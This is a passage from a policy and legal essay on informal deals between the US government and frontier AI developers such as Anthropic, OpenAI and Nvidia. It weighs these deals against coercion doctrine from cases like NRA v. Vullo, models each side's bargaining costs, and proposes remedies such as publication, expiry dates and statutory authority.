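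Ten years after their paper on the financial crisis, Davidoff Solomon and Zaring returned to the subject in *Transactional Administration* (2018). They accept deals in a crisis because quick action is often worth the drawbacks. Outside a crisis, they think the usual purpose of a deal is to avoid the legislative and administrative process. They judge deals by whether there is an emergency, rather than by Wu's test of whether the facts are uncertain.

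The facts about frontier AI are nearly always uncertain, but emergencies are much rarer. The June order against Anthropic could pass both the uncertainty test and the emergency test if the reported bypass was as dangerous as officials claimed. A standing review of frontier models passes only Wu's uncertainty test, and it will be harder to defend even on his terms once such reviews become routine.

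### The case against informality

Critics can set out their argument in the same way:

1. When terms are unpublished, courts, Congress and the public cannot review them.
2. Officials can treat firms in the same position differently.
3. They can punish a firm that refuses.
4. The government and the firm come to depend on each other.
5. Arrangements lapse when the officials who made them leave.
6. The public is therefore better served by general rules, even slow ones.

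In a Harvard Kennedy School interview about the television host Jimmy Kimmel, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), described how a threat can escape review. The FCC's current chairman, Brendan Carr, threatened action without a formal agency decision, and ABC temporarily took Kimmel off the air. Wheeler said this denied another commissioner a vote and avoided a court ruling on whether the threat was legal. The Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank, makes a similar complaint about AI oversight through "private phone calls between cabinet officials and company executives".

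Courts can act quickly, although supporters of informal arrangements may argue that they are slow. Judge Lin suspended the measures against Anthropic 17 days after the company sued, about as long as the export order lasted. A bigger obstacle to court review than delay is that outsiders often have no right to challenge a deal between other parties, as Davidoff Solomon and Zaring point out.

Unequal treatment can be justified because models differ. If only one model can break into major operating systems unaided, a restriction on that model alone is fair. But a rival cannot check the comparison without a published measure. One source told Axios that a common scale for the severity of bypasses might have prevented the export controls on Anthropic. Informality did not save time in that case, because the two sides had to negotiate a standard during the shutdown.

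A government can punish a company without making a final decision against it. The Yale Journal on Regulation discusses a lawsuit that Disney, which owns ABC, brought after the FCC told Disney's ABC stations to apply early for licence renewal and put their licences under accelerated review. The FCC had not refused any renewal, but the cost of responding and the uncertainty for advertisers began at once. An AI developer under an open-ended review could lose customers in the same way.

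General rules alone do not prevent retaliation, since the Pentagon used two statutes to exclude Anthropic. But those statutes required officials to write down their reasons, and Judge Lin relied on that written record when she ruled against the government.

So far there is less evidence of mutual dependence. Civilian agencies quickly stopped using Claude, and the Pentagon has several other suppliers. The concern is more about what would happen if a developer failed. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue that the two companies would be too valuable to the public to let fail. They propose turning the companies into public agencies, with no golden parachutes for executives or investors. This would replace private bargains with oversight by Congress, but a government that owned the leading models would have a reason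 to protect them from competitors.

Informal arrangements do not always outlast the officials who made them. CAISI's testing agreements survived a change of president, but the Homeland Security advisory board did not. Formal executive actions can be short-lived too, since the Biden administration's 2023 executive order did not survive and its AI Diffusion Rule never took full effect. A statute is harder to undo than any of these, so this record supports legislation but not formal executive action in general. Policy can also change while the same officials remain. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) called the May testing agreements a striking turn for a government that had promised light regulation.

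### When a request becomes coercion

American law lets officials try to persuade a company but sometimes forbids them to coerce it. The Supreme Court based this distinction on the First Amendment, so it mainly protects speech.

In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of publications it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions, and police officers visited afterwards. The commission could not impose penalties itself, as the opinion excerpted in Rieders Travis' *Constitutional Law-Second Amendment-Right to Bear Arms-Blacklisting of NRA* notes, but the Supreme Court held that its notices were unconstitutional censorship. A request can be coercive even if the official who makes it cannot carry out the threat alone.

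In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association accused New York's insurance and banking regulator, Maria Vullo, of pressing companies to drop it because of its views on guns. It alleged that she had offered to overlook unrelated violations by the insurer Lloyd's if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the NRA, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*. Under the ruling, an offer to overlook violations can be part of unlawful coercion, just as a threat can.

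The Court decided only that the NRA's allegations, if true, would amount to a violation, and it sent the case back. In July 2025 the appeals court held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. The opinion does not shield advocacy groups from ordinary regulation, according to the Daily Herald's *Supreme Court clears the way for the NRA's free speech lawsuit*.

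*Murthy v. Missouri*, decided four weeks after *Vullo*, shows how hard it can be to bring such a case. Two states and several social media users accused federal officials of pressuring platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Court held, by six votes to three, that they had no standing to seek an injunction, because the platforms had their own reasons for removing posts and the plaintiffs had not shown that officials were likely to cause them further harm. The Court did not decide whether the officials had coerced the platforms.

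The Congressional Research Service describes four factors that several appeals courts use to find that line: the official's words and tone, whether the official has regulatory authority, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences. According to The Daily Signal's *Guns, Germs, and Speech*, no factor is decisive, and judges must consider the official's conduct as a whole.

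The evidence on these factors is mixed for the GPT‑5.6 preview. No one has reported an explicit threat, but OpenAI's staff reportedly worried about the recent order against Anthropic. Altman later called the talks "a very productive process", and the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release, Axios reported. Altman and the White House both had reasons to play down any pressure.

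Even if a judge found coercion, OpenAI would still have to show that officials were suppressing speech. Courts have not settled whether providing an AI model counts as speech, and officials would say they were preventing cyberattacks. A customer left out of the preview would have the same difficulty as the plaintiffs in *Murthy*, because OpenAI had its own safety reasons for a gradual release. Anthropic's retaliation claim was stronger because it concerned public criticism of the Pentagon, which is clearly protected speech.

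### What each side loses by walking away

In practice, whether a firm resists depends more on what refusal would cost than on its legal rights. A firm that cares only about money should accept a demand if

cost of accepting < loss if officials retaliate × probability that they do.

Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year, including $100 million from the government. Officials demand a contract term that would drive away other customers worth $300 million a year. If the government can only cancel its contracts, the developer should refuse even if cancellation is certain. The government would lose one supplier among several, so neither side has much power over the other.

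Now suppose a developer of the same size earns nothing from the government but needs its permission to serve foreigners. It cannot identify foreign users quickly, so an export order would force it to shut down its whole product, as happened to Anthropic. An 18-day shutdown would cost about $986 million in revenue. If officials ask for a limited preview that would cost $200 million, the developer should agree when it thinks the chance of an order is above about 20%, even if no official has mentioned one.

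The government would also lose from an export order, which shuts out American businesses that use the model and people who rely on it to find security flaws, and makes allies less willing to depend on American technology. These losses grow each day the order is in force, which gives a widely used developer some leverage. The developer has less leverage before an order is issued, because officials may underestimate the damage or doubt that the model is safe.

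Nvidia also needs export permission, which helps explain why a company with good legal arguments may not sue. If it sold $1 billion of chips in China that cost $400 million to make, it would keep $350 million after paying the government 25% of the revenue, or $600 million without the charge. If losing its licences would leave it with nothing from these sales, suing would make financial sense only if it had at least a 58% chance of both winning and keeping its licences.

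Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February, when its contract was small, and made concessions in June to end a dispute over its main product. Money only partly explains the difference, because Hegseth's threats in February went far beyond the contract. Anthropic had also publicly committed to its two limits, and it could challenge a designation in court.

### Six arrangements under the five tests

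| | Publication | Enforcement | Review | Generality | Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing agreements | Summary only | No known penalties | Little for a court to examine | Several developers, but outsiders cannot compare the terms | Early models, in return for expert testing |
| GPT‑5.6 preview | OpenAI's account only | No known penalty, but officials had export powers | No order to challenge | One company | Delay and customers' names, in return for a path to general release |
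| Anthropic's export settlement | Some commitments public, full terms not | The government can reimpose controls, and Anthropic has no equivalent remedy | Difficult, because Anthropic agreed | One company | Cooperation on future models, in return for the end of controls |
| Charge on Nvidia's H200 sales | The proclamation is public | The government can collect the duty and withhold licences | Nvidia could sue, at some risk to its licences | Similar terms for AMD and Intel | 25% of revenue, in return for access to China |
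| White House Accord | Full text | No penalties | Mainly through deception claims | Same text for six companies | Controls and audits, with no stated return |
| UK memorandum with Google DeepMind | Full text | Not legally binding | No duty for a court to enforce | Other developers have different memoranda | Priority access for testers, in return for research cooperation |

The arrangements whose terms are easiest to read impose the least legal obligation. The exception is Nvidia's charge, whose formal terms became public only when the government turned it into an import duty. Publishing an arrangement's text therefore does little on its own to make it enforceable. The means of enforcement that do exist mostly help the government.

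### Remedies and the objections to them

Davidoff Solomon and Zaring propose that the government publish its deals, though it could still withhold technical thresholds for security reasons. The main objection is that officials might put less in writing. Freedom of Information Act requests would then produce few records, and most of the White House is exempt from the Act. An exception is the Office of Science and Technology Policy, one of the two offices that reportedly asked OpenAI for the limited release.

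An expiry date would stop a temporary measure from becoming permanent. Cortez recommends using threats only as a short step towards binding rules, as the FCC did when it turned its early guidance on internet access into regulation. For example, a restriction on a model could end after 60 days unless the agency published its reasons for renewing it. Developers might then wait for the restriction to expire instead of fixing the problem, and officials might renew every restriction with the same paragraph. But a developer that loses sales each day is unlikely to wait, and a court could reject a renewal that gave no real reasons.

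Equal terms for firms in the same position would make it harder for the government to favour a friend or punish a critic. Deciding which firms are in the same position is difficult, since two models may be equally good at finding software flaws but have very different safeguards. Identical duties could also hurt a small developer that cannot afford a team to deal with Washington. Equal terms could instead mean that every firm takes the same published test and its duties depend on the result.

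Congress could give an agency clear authority to test models and delay a release. Davidoff Solomon and Zaring wanted deals to rest on explicit legal authority, though they expected courts to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of a statute. The Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024, so an agency would now need clearer wording. The main objection is that a broad statute might simply legalise the bargaining. The Volokh Conspiracy raised this concern about the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which gave financial regulators wide discretion after the rescues. Zaring replied that the act probably had not replaced regulation by deal, which governments found "a very hard habit to break". An AI statute would therefore also need to limit officials' discretion.

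Regular reports to Congress would suit arrangements that must stay partly secret. A legal duty to report would make it harder for officials to ignore questions like those four House members asked Lutnick in June. But a report usually arrives after the deal, and members who read a classified one cannot tell voters what it contains. Independent audits might partly address these problems. After the 2008 bank rescues, an independent inspector examined the records and published what officials had left out.
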